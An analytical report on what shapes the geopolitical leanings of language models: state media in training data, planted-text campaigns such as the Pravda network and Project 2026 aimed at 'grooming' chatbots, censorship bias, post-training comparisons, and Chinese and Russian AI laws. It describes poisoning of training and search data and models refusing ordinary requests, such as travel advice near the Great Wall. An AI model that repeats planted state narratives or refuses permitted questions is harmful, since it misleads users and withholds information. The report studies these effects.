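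In the larger test, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the bigger model, Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For both companies, the percentage was higher for the more capable model.

The gap also appeared with questions that real people had asked. The researchers used 822 Chinese prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Only an estimated 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics, but almost half of those requests asked the model to write something, such as a school essay. A user who hands in such an essay passes on the model's leaning under their own name.

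These audits show that the language of a prompt affects the answer, but not why. The gap between Chinese and English answers could also come from text that Chinese people write freely, which may be more favorable to China than English text is. Ozerov's explanation, that models infer who is asking from the language, would predict the same gap. The Llama experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but it can't show how much of GPT-4o's gap comes from state media.

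In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. This excluded languages like French and Arabic, whose training text comes from many media systems. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. In countries with little press freedom, the answers were usually more favourable in the national language than in English. In countries with the most press freedom, they were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language.

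As in Chupilkin's study of the war in Ukraine, poor language skills could produce a similar pattern, since a model that knows little Turkmen might leave out criticism that it would include in English. The researchers dropped languages that GPT-4o translated unreliably, and they also asked about the United States and China in the remaining languages. If weak language skills made answers blander, answers about these two countries should have become more favourable too. They generally didn't, although answers in the languages of less free countries did favour China to some degree. Poor language skills are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

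The result is also uncertain because only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two least free categories, and those countries differ from freer ones such as Sweden in many ways besides their media. The LLM judge picked the answer more favourable to the country, so patriotic writing that no government ordered could raise the score.

### The same tests on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and its main audits date from late 2023 to early 2025. By the time it was published, companies had essentially retired the commercial models it tested. The researchers so repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the cross-national audit on models from 2026, and published the results on a website.

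The earlier findings still held after two further years of development. Good Authority reports that across 38 countries, the less open a country's media, the more often GPT-5.5's answers in that country's language favoured those in power.

The website's page *Memorization Evidence* reports higher memorisation rates in newer and larger models, but the test also became easier to pass. The researchers instructed the new models to continue the text directly, allowed them replies of up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and counted a match anywhere in the reply. They applied the looser matching to the old models too, but only to the short replies they had saved. Some of the increase could therefore come from the change in method. Comparing the two kinds of phrase within one model is safer, and the models still completed official phrases more often than ordinary ones.

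Refusals complicate the cross-national results. According to the website's *Cross-National Audit*, the researchers now leave out every question that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. DeepSeek's score is therefore based on about two thirds of the questions, and the missing third is unlikely to be random.

The retraining experiments need repeating at a larger scale more than any other part of the argument. The researchers have tried retraining only two small Llama models, and the best open-weight models are now far more capable than either.

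### Influence without owning or regulating the model

If the argument is right, a government can influence a model that it neither builds nor regulates, even without planning to. Beijing has no authority over Anthropic, but text from the Chinese government reaches Claude through the open web. Good Authority states that the researchers have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence AI models in the past, and Osmonbekov adds that the study doesn't show Beijing manipulating any American company.

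Comparisons between countries' models can miss this kind of influence entirely. If state media made an American model and a Chinese model more favourable to Beijing by the same amount, the developer effect would not change, and an audit that compared only the two models would not detect the influence of state media on either.

Training text shared by developers in both countries can't fully explain the models' leanings, however. Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, and R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek may have trained on more state media than OpenAI did, or R1's extra leaning may come from law and company choices.

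The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence on models if it publishes a lot, repeats the same wording and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. State media often meet these conditions, and they rarely charge readers. Many independent newspapers have paywalls, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing to keep their articles out of training data. They may have good reasons, but the text that remains freely available then favours governments more.

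In a smaller study of 41 national vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that official health advice, like propaganda, influences a model's answers in the language of the country that issued it. Parents would presumably want health advice to have this influence.

### Text that censors removed

Governments also change training text by deleting some of it. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call the result censorship bias. A model trained on what remains after deletions, alterations and self-censorship may become less likely to express views that censors prohibit and more likely to express views they allow.

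Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish Chinese text that had passed through censorship from text that had not, with 91% accuracy. Using it as part of their test, they found evidence of censorship bias in every popular model they examined. They worry most about Chinese speakers abroad, who can read uncensored newspapers but may get chatbot answers in Chinese that omit what censors removed.

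A classifier of this kind can detect differences other than censorship. People writing on the mainland use different vocabulary and write about different topics than people elsewhere, so a model that imitates mainland writing could look censored for that reason alone. The *Nature* experiment added official text but never removed critical text, so it doesn't measure the effect of removal. Training two copies of a model on the same Chinese collection, one with the deleted posts restored, would measure that effect directly.

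### Planting text on purpose

State newspapers are written for people, and AI models learn from them as a side effect, but the Pravda network seems to have been aimed mainly at the models. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign interference online, exposed this group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a language model from the Latvian company Tilde, cites later investigations that counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 alone. Those investigations concluded that its main purpose was apparently to flood training data, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

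Leaked documents describe a similar plan in more detail. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 files for Bloomberg. The files appear to come from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that works for the Kremlin and is under sanctions from the United States, Britain and the European Union. The plan, called Project 2026, calls for imitation Wikipedias, news outlets and invented think tanks to influence both people and chatbots.

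One proposal, dated less than two months before Armenia's June 2026 election, was for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian passages added to the most-read pages. A document about Germany reports 200,000 finished web pages and sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they consider the files genuine. Its reporters also used internet records to confirm that 42 websites in the agency's screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian address.

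The files are evidence of intent but poor evidence of success, because a contractor has an incentive to make its plans sound effective to the officials who pay for them. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won decisively, and the hosting company suspended three Armenian imitation sites that Bloomberg had found. At 100 edited articles a month, the agency would need more than five years to produce the 6,400 examples that shifted Llama 2, a small model that was trained on them under unusually favourable conditions. The 200,000 pages could have more effect if they exist and developers collect them.

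Some accounts claim more than the documents support. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes thousands of fake websites and presents the effect on AI systems as an established fact. Baker and Bengani do not report thousands of fake websites or an established effect on AI systems.

Russia also has Ruwiki, an encyclopedia that is open about its origin. It began in 2023 as a copy of the Russian Wikipedia, and its editors then rewrote the articles on subjects that matter to the Kremlin, describing the Bucha massacre, for example, as a "provocation". Most of its pages look like ordinary reference material to a developer collecting text automatically.

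Other governments have tried this. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israeli-funded outlet that publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to pick up. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) identifies the Hanover Institute for Public Policy as a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 unsigned reports in just over a week.

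### Do chatbots learn planted text or look it up?

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through its training data or its search tool. Text learned in training stays in the model's weights and appears in answers without a source. A page found through search is often cited, and it stops affecting answers once the tool no longer returns it. The Hanover Institute's reports could influence search results within days of publication, but through training they could influence only models whose data was collected after the reports appeared.

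*TildeOpen LLM* cites a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated false narratives from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. A chatbot can repeat a Russian story without having got it from that network, since the same story may circulate in state media and on social networks, so the audit does not prove that the grooming worked, although many people think it does. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found only two links to Pravda sites in 300 answers about the war. NewsGuard had asked about particular false stories, and a search for an obscure falsehood may turn up little except the sites that spread it. The institute asked more general questions about the war, for which better sources are plentiful.

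Limited access to news sites makes the shortage of good sources worse. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) points out that chatbots favour pages that their users can open, which gives state media an advantage over paywalled newspapers. Most big Western news sites also block AI companies' crawlers because the companies don't pay them. On this view, a chatbot may cite a state outlet simply because the better article was unavailable, regardless of what the model has learned.

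Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of what models say about Iran in Persian, shows how to study the search side. It classifies every cited site by who runs and funds it, from the Iranian state to opposition groups. It couldn't classify the sites behind 7.3% of the citations, most of which were anonymous, recently registered Persian sites. Chatbots therefore do cite new sites with unknown owners, though these sites don't necessarily belong to a government.

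The evidence that models learn from state media in their training data comes mainly from Waight and colleagues, and it only partly applies to planted text. Common Crawl takes a roughly random sample of the web addresses it knows, whether or not anyone visits them, so publishing millions of unread pages could influence models. The number of articles the Pravda network publishes each year is similar to the 3.1 million Chinese documents that matched state-coordinated media. But those documents are all in one language and repeat wording that the state has promoted for years. The network's articles are spread over many languages, and the makers of training sets remove duplicates. Planted text probably has the most influence in languages with little training data. If 100,000 planted pages remained after cleaning, they would make up 0.1% of a collection of 100 million documents but 10% of a collection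 of one million.

Fairly simple tests could show whether a model got a planted story from its training data or from web search. A tester could ask the same model about the story with search on and then off. If the model repeats the story only with search on, it was looking it up. Repeating a story newer than its training data also points to search. The phrase-completion test would also work, using wording found only on Pravda sites.

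Tilde already removes the network's sites and others under EU sanctions from its training data and filters Russian text by topic, which to its knowledge no developer had done before. Filtering by topic can catch copies of the network's articles on unrelated sites, which a list of banned addresses would miss. It could also remove honest Russian reporting on the same subjects and leave the model less able to answer questions about the war in Russian. Training the model with and without the filter would measure both the harm planted text does and the knowledge lost by filtering.

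## Models compared before and after post-training

Developers of open-weight models sometimes publish the base model alongside the finished one. Both have the same pretraining, so if they judge the same case differently, post-training should be the cause. Bladon and Bent compared seven such pairs in May 2026. Four come from Chinese companies: Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba), GLM 4 (Zhipu), Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) and Yi 1.5 (01.AI). The others are Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) from the United States, and Mistral from France. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training rather than pretraining. Their evidence is strong for Qwen but much weaker for the rest, and the conclusion seems to contradict the experiments in which extra state media changed Llama 2's answers.

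### From an invented incident to a score

Like Abboud and colleagues, Bladon and Bent used invented events with interchangeable countries. They wrote 79 incidents, such as a confrontation over airspace, in which any two of eight countries (28 pairs) can play either part. The model reads an incident and must answer A or B when asked which country's action was justified. In a separate run, it must say which action was unjustified.

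The score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the two letters, not on the letter it ends up printing:

score = ln [p(letter for China) / p(letter for the other country)]

Suppose a model gives China's letter, A, a probability of 0.60 and the other country's letter, B, 0.15. The score is ln(0.60/0.15) = ln 4, or about +1.39. But the model may be more likely to choose A whichever country it stands for. If the countries swap places and China's letter gets 0.30 against 0.60, the score is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. The average of the two scores is +0.35, which means odds of only about 1.4 to 1 in China's favour.

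The two opposite questions provide a second check. A model that sides with China should score above zero when asked who was justified and below zero when asked who was unjustified. If both scores are positive, the model is probably reacting to a word or a position. Bladon and Bent ran every incident through 14 models in three languages (42 combinations) and kept the incidents where the two scores had opposite signs in at least 70% of combinations. This left 31 of the 79 incidents. A 50% threshold would have kept 75, and every reported effect would still have gone in the same direction.

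### Qwen 2.5

Qwen's base model scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After post-training, Qwen scored +2.91. Since e^2.91 is about 18, the finished model's odds were roughly 18 to 1 in China's favour. The change is 2.91 − (−0.15) = 3.06, and e^3.06 is about 21, so post-training multiplied the odds by 21. (The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where Qwen ended up.)

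The result holds up well when the test changes. Three other wordings of the question produced a lean in the same direction. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible cut the English score from +3.09 to +1.37 without removing the lean. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. Qwen can't have read about an invented country's foreign policy, so a Chinese-sounding name was apparently enough to produce the preference.

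When the researchers let Qwen write a sentence or two before choosing, its choices split almost evenly, so odds of 18 to 1 don't mean that a user would see it side with China 18 times out of 19. It tended to pick whichever country was B and then justify that choice. With China as B, it wrote that China's action seemed more justified, and it wrote the same about Indonesia in the mirror image of the incident. The probabilities still showed a preference for China, but a smaller one of +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1.

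### The other six models

The other Chinese models changed much less, or started from somewhere else.

| Chinese model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Only Qwen clearly favoured China after post-training. GLM and Baichuan moved towards China but ended near neutral. Yi moved slightly away from China. It favoured China over the United States and, barely, over Japan, but favoured Canada, France, Indonesia, Venezuela and Australia over China.

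Yi is a counterexample only because Bladon and Bent checked how each model begins a reply. Yi often starts with an opening bracket, as in "(A)". Scoring only bare letters gives −0.22, which would make Yi seem to have moved towards China, but supplying the bracket gives −0.72. GLM begins every reply with a line break, so scoring only bare letters would make it seem to refuse every question.

All three Western models moved away from China, ending at −0.96 for Llama, −1.01 for Gemma and −2.77 for Mistral. Mistral's answers also depended heavily on language. It favoured France only when asked in French, and switching from English to French raised France's score by 1.91, which multiplies the odds by almost seven. Its lean against China was −3.02 with everything in English but only −0.07 in Chinese. Translating only the incident into Chinese removed the lean, while translating only the question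 removed about two thirds of it.

Qwen's score fell from +3.09 in English to +1.86 in Chinese, the opposite of what most audits would predict. Chinese prompts raised the score in five of the seven finished models, but this could easily be chance, and Bladon and Bent could not distinguish the trend from the one already present in the base models. Some of the language effect may therefore predate post-training. Claude translated the incidents, so awkward phrasing could also contribute.

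### Six out of seven

Six of the seven shifts went in the direction associated with the developer's region. If each shift were a coin toss, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125

That p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and with seven models only a unanimous result would have met it. Bladon and Bent also ran a t-test, which accounts for the size of the shifts, and got p = 0.032. But the t-test used only seven numbers, and Qwen and Mistral shifted much more than Baichuan or Yi.

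Two of the base models are also doubtful baselines. GLM's behaves unlike all the others, and Bladon and Bent could not verify that Zhipu had released it without post-training. Mistral's gives the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.0004 in English, so it almost never answers the question, and the ratio between the two letters is very weak evidence of its leaning. Without GLM and Mistral, the count is four out of five, and the same calculation gives p = 0.375.

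The word "region" is also a problem because the score measures only favour towards China. A Western model therefore counts as following its developer whenever it becomes less favourable to China. The Western models favoured China least when its opponent was Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and most when its opponent was the United States. An American model loyal to its own country should do the reverse. A mild tendency to side with the weaker country would fit these results better.

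*PowerBench* (2026) tested whether models respond differently to requests that shift power between countries when the countries swap roles. Its researchers expected the bias to follow the developer's country, but American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction on every type of request. This is another reason to be cautious about generalising from Bladon and Bent's seven pairs, whose models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. It doesn't refute their findings, because helping a country is different from judging it to be in the right.

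The comparison shows that Alibaba's post-training greatly changed how one model judged incidents involving China. It can't show whether Alibaba intended the change. Training for helpfulness or caution could shift a model's preference between countries as a side effect. Deliberate training can also shift a model's political views, at least on domestic politics. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), researchers trained two finished models towards left-wing or right-wing views, and the models' opinions shifted in all five languages tested.

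### How both findings can be true

The retraining experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that post-training is not the only source of a model's leanings. The differences between their copies of Llama 2 survived identical post-training, though that training was brief and entirely in English. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used much more post-training. It varied the text about AI in four models' pretraining data, then trained all four on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The models pretrained on favourable accounts of AI still behaved better than the baseline. The study was not about geopolitics, but its result makes it hard to argue that ordinary post-training simply erases the effects of pretraining.

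Bladon and Bent kept the pretraining fixed and changed the post-training. Waight and colleagues did the reverse. Each design can show that one stage matters, and neither can show that the other stage doesn't. These invented scores for a single model would produce both findings:

| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Ordinary text and state media | +0.1 | +2.0 |

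The final leaning depends on the combination of state media text and post-training. The base model was almost neutral even with the state media, which added only 0.1 to its score, and post-training then produced a large shift. After post-training, the state media added 1.0, doubling the score. Attributing the leaning to post-training alone or to the text alone would therefore miss how much the effect of each depends on the other.

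This could happen because a base model imitates many writers, whose opposing views could cancel out to a score near zero. Post-training makes the model answer in a more consistent voice and influences which voice that is, but the pretraining text determines which voices the model can imitate and how well. Bladon and Bent accept a version of this explanation, in which post-training may partly make an existing preference visible to a forced-choice test. They think this is less likely for Qwen, whose base model chose A or B 99.8% of the time. That rate shows the base model could answer in the required format, but its neutral average could still have hidden opposing views.

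The test also covers different subjects from scripted Chinese news. Bladon and Bent needed incidents in which any country could play either part, which ruled out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Scripted Chinese news contains a lot about the Communist Party and its leaders, and presumably very little about hypothetical disputes with countries such as Canada. A base model could learn from all of it and still look neutral on this test.

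A study of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, suggests that the kind of preference matters. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested four stages of the 7-billion-parameter version with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice. One was to name a random popular butterfly. They asked each question 30 times directly and in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and multiplied two shares:

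depth = share of direct answers giving the favourite × share of reworded answers giving that same favourite

After the first stage of post-training, Olmo named the monarch every time when asked directly and 93% of the time in the other settings, for a depth of 0.93. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of the direct answers but only 13% of the reworded ones, for a depth of about 0.09. Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if the favourite makes up more than 65% of direct answers and the depth exceeds 0.40. They call it shallow if it meets the first condition but not the second.

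Between the base model and the end of post-training, deep preferences rose from 9.8% to 12.6% of the questions, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Deep preferences were also more likely to match the base model's favourite answer. If judgements about countries work like this, post-training would produce many leanings that depend on the wording, while the more stable ones would mostly come from pretraining. Qwen only partly fits this pattern. Its preference for China survived rewording even though its base model showed none, but its written choices flipped when the countries swapped places, so the preference was not very stable.

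### What happens inside the models

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier could identify questions that are politically sensitive in China from the numbers a model computes while processing them. The classifier separated sensitive questions from ordinary ones perfectly, but it did equally well with randomly shuffled labels, because it had thousands of numbers with which to fit only 48 questions. Frank therefore trained it on five subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested it on a sixth. It was still right 94 to 100% of the time in eight models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

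An American model therefore also detects that these questions are sensitive, but the models' responses vary widely. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) reports that human labelers classed 94% of Qwen2.5's answers in Chinese as propaganda, while they classed 88% of those from GLM-4, also a Chinese model, as accurate. They classed 59% of Phi-4-mini's as evasive. Frank interprets this to mean that models learn to detect sensitive subjects easily, and that each company's post-training teaches its model how to respond. This fits Bladon and Bent's finding that Chinese companies' models differ. But these models also learned from different pretraining text, so comparing the finished versions can't prove when in training the responses arose.

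Frank removed the censorship in four models by erasing their internal signal for political sensitivity. Three then gave accurate answers, so they already contained the facts. The fourth often substituted the wrong historical event, apparently because its factual knowledge and its censorship were encoded together.

Refusal seems to work as a cascade. In Qwen3, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2, a small component partway through the model helps to start it, and later components strengthen it. No single component controls refusal. In one test, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 requests after Frank disabled the starting component, and still refused 18 after he disabled 26 components across the model.

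A model's tendency to give slanted answers is at least partly separate from its tendency to refuse. In one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while slanted answers became more extreme. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that removing refusals left a bias about Taiwan in place.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, searched for internal patterns that one model has and another lacks. In Qwen3-8B they found a pattern they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it turned a refusal about Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 had an "American exceptionalism" pattern, and strengthening it made a balanced answer assert American superiority. The American pattern did not appear in every run of the search, and weakening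 it had no clear effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether either pattern came from the training text or from explicit training.

### An experiment on one model

To settle the question, researchers would need real scores for the invented table above. They could train two copies of an open model such as Olmo 3 from scratch, one with state media mixed in throughout and the other with independent reporting on the same subjects. They would then make two post-trained versions of each copy, one trained without political material and one rewarded for giving a government's preferred answers. They would test every version, including the base models, on Bladon and Bent's incidents and on open questions about China's institutions. To test the base models without requiring them to answer a quiz, they could compare the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "China's action was justified"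 and "China's action was not justified".

If the copies already differed as base models and still differed after both kinds of post-training, the text would be an independent source of the leaning. If post-training made the two copies alike, the text would have little effect on the finished product. If they differed only after post-training, the leaning would come from the two stages combined, as in the table.

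An easier first step, which Bladon and Bent recommend, is to run their test on the checkpoints that Olmo's developers have already released. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested Olmo checkpoints for a different bias, a preference for harmless options. In the chat version of Olmo 3.1, this bias rose sharply when the developers trained the model on comparisons between better and worse replies. A reasoning version went through the same stages with comparisons of reasoning quality and never developed the bias, which suggests that the content of the comparisons caused it, not the training method.

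Some biases have no such clear starting point. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that a small Olmo 2 model's score for nationality stereotypes stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 across the stages of post-training. Testing released checkpoints can show when a leaning appears, but only retraining on different text can show whether the original text made the leaning more likely. Even that experiment would only show what can happen in Olmo, and outsiders could not learn what happened in Qwen without the examples and ratings Alibaba used to train it.

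## Laws that tell developers what a model may say

Some governments regulate what a model may write, so developers cannot always choose their post-training examples freely. China requires companies to keep certain content out of their models' answers. Russia plans to test models for their values, but only those whose developers want state support or government customers. The United States has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies, and its consumer-protection regulator has proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering as deception.

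### China's rules

The central text is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (the Measures). According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other regulators in July 2023. They took effect that August.

Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. These terms are so broad that an accurate answer about Taiwan's elections could count as undermining national unity, and a summary of UN findings on Xinjiang could count as harming the nation's image. The company has to make that judgement, and the CAC can fine it or shut it down for getting it wrong. China has long policed social media in the same way,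 with companies censoring posts under the regulator's supervision.

Article 17 requires a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before launching a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Pan and Xu cite CAC figures showing that 238 generative AI services completed the filing in 2024. Article 17 applies to services offered to the public, not to models as such, so it is narrower than Pan and Xu's description of the Measures as requiring government approval of every Chinese model before release.

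The Measures don't set numerical targets. Those come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its "GB/T" label means it is recommended rather than compulsory. But according to its introduction, it supports the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax are among the organisations that helped draft it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

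The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values and nine concern discrimination, while the others include copyright, privacy and unreliable answers. The keyword library of at least 10,000 entries must include at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so each company decides how to spread the other 7,500. Companies must update the library every week. They must also suspend users who keep entering forbidden content, which may explain the account-level censorship that Pan and Xu encountered.

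### A limit on refusals

The standard also describes how to test a model's answers.

| What the test covers | Questions prepared | Questions used | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

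The last row matters most for geopolitical leanings. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model tested on 300 of these questions fails if it refuses more than 15. A company therefore has to produce a model that answers most questions about Chinese politics without harming the national image, rather than one that refuses them all.

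This is a plausible reason for the pattern Ozerov found in October 2026, when most recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. The timing is only suggestive, though, because the standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid refusals, which annoy users.

The standard sets the subjects and pass marks but not the questions. Two companies could both pass with models that treat the same subject quite differently, so differences between Chinese models don't show that the law has no effect.

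The standard also restricts what text Chinese models can be trained on. Companies must check a sample from each source, and they may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes harm to the national image. A Taiwanese news site that calls the island a country on more than one page in twenty could therefore be off limits. Companies must then filter the text they collect. Text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign, and a company that uses foreign text must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text.

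### Weights published for download

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface, and its requirements cover such services, not the publication of weights. Neither text therefore covers a German company that runs Qwen for German customers, and neither seems to cover a Chinese company that only publishes weights for use abroad.

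The rules can still affect the downloadable model. The 90% test applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter on the company's servers can't help a model pass. The developer has to change the model itself, and those changes stay in the downloaded version. Lin found that part of DeepSeek-R1's censorship remained there.

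The Measures do not forbid a developer from training one version of a model for mainland users and publishing another abroad. But a second version costs money to train and test, and many foreign users choose a model for its coding ability and may never ask it about Tibet. The law's influence abroad therefore depends partly on whether foreign customers care enough about such topics to make a second version worthwhile.

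### How the regulator enforces the rules

Besides reviewing paperwork, the CAC has conducted compliance audits in which its teams concentrated on getting "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank quoted by Pan and Xu. From April to July 2025 the agency also ran a campaign called "Clear and Bright: Rectifying the Abuse of AI Technology".

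Its report on the campaign in Beijing describes changes at several companies. Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, which affects what future models learn. Companies including 360 and DeepInsight improved the filters that recognise and block politically sensitive and pornographic content. The report is a regulator's account of its own success and doesn't show how much any model's answers changed.

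### Pan and Xu's case that regulation matters

Pan and Xu tested whether political censorship shows up in models' answers by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. They ran 100 conversations with nearly every model, asking all the questions in random order in each conversation. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese.

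| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–2.8% |

Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI judgements over 90% of the time. The phrases also included "I do not know", so some of the refusals may reflect gaps in a model's knowledge. The Chinese and American models differed less clearly in accuracy than in refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American models' range of 6 to 10%.

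A higher refusal rate could have causes other than the law. Chinese developers might have trained on text with gaps in it, had less money and expertise, or built their models for customers with different tastes. Pan and Xu offer three comparisons as evidence against these explanations.

The researchers first compared how often each model refused in Chinese and in English. If gaps in Chinese training text caused the refusals, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This is good evidence that the language of the question isn't the main cause. It is weaker evidence about training text, because what a model learns in one language can carry over to another. A model would also refuse in both languages if its Chinese developer had filtered the English text too.

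The second comparison used 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank a lot. General weakness therefore can't explain the whole gap, because a model that refused for that reason, or because its customers preferred short answers, should have refused these questions about as often as the rest.

But the comparison doesn't show whether worse answers come from a company's restrictions or from gaps in the training text. Pan and Xu chose the 30 questions using their own judgement, then checked that information on each subject was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. A Chinese developer could therefore easily find text on the less sensitive subjects. A model whose training text omitted a banned protest and a model trained not to discuss it would both do worse on the sensitive questions.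 Frank's experiments help a little, since three of the four models had learned the facts but withheld them.

The third comparison is over time. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused least of the four Chinese models. This is consistent with the Measures increasing refusals, but ChatGLM would have had a one-in-four chance of ranking lowest even if they had no effect. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate. Its developers were already under some pressure, because the CAC had published a draft of the Measures in April 2023 and China already censored other online content. ChatGLM's 10% refusal rate was still well above the American models' rates.

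Pan and Xu's study is observational, and they conclude only that regulation "may be an important factor" in the refusals. Taken together, the comparisons make deliberate restriction by companies the best single explanation of the gap in refusals, but they don't show how much of that restriction the Measures require and how much companies add out of caution. No article of the Measures seems to require some refusals, such as when DeepSeek wouldn't give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

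Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. A better test of the law would put the same questions to successive Qwen models released before and after the standard took effect in November 2025, and to a series of American models for comparison. If refusals fell and endorsements rose only in Qwen, the limit on refusals would be a likely cause. It would also help to compare a company's service inside China with its service abroad, since ChinaTalk's findings on Qianwen and Baichuan suggest that the two differ.

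### Russia's test of values

Russia's law on AI, which President Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026, covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national". According to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, a law firm's analysis (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), a Russian developer must produce every component of a sovereign model, while a national model may include foreign components released under an open licence. Both must process and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

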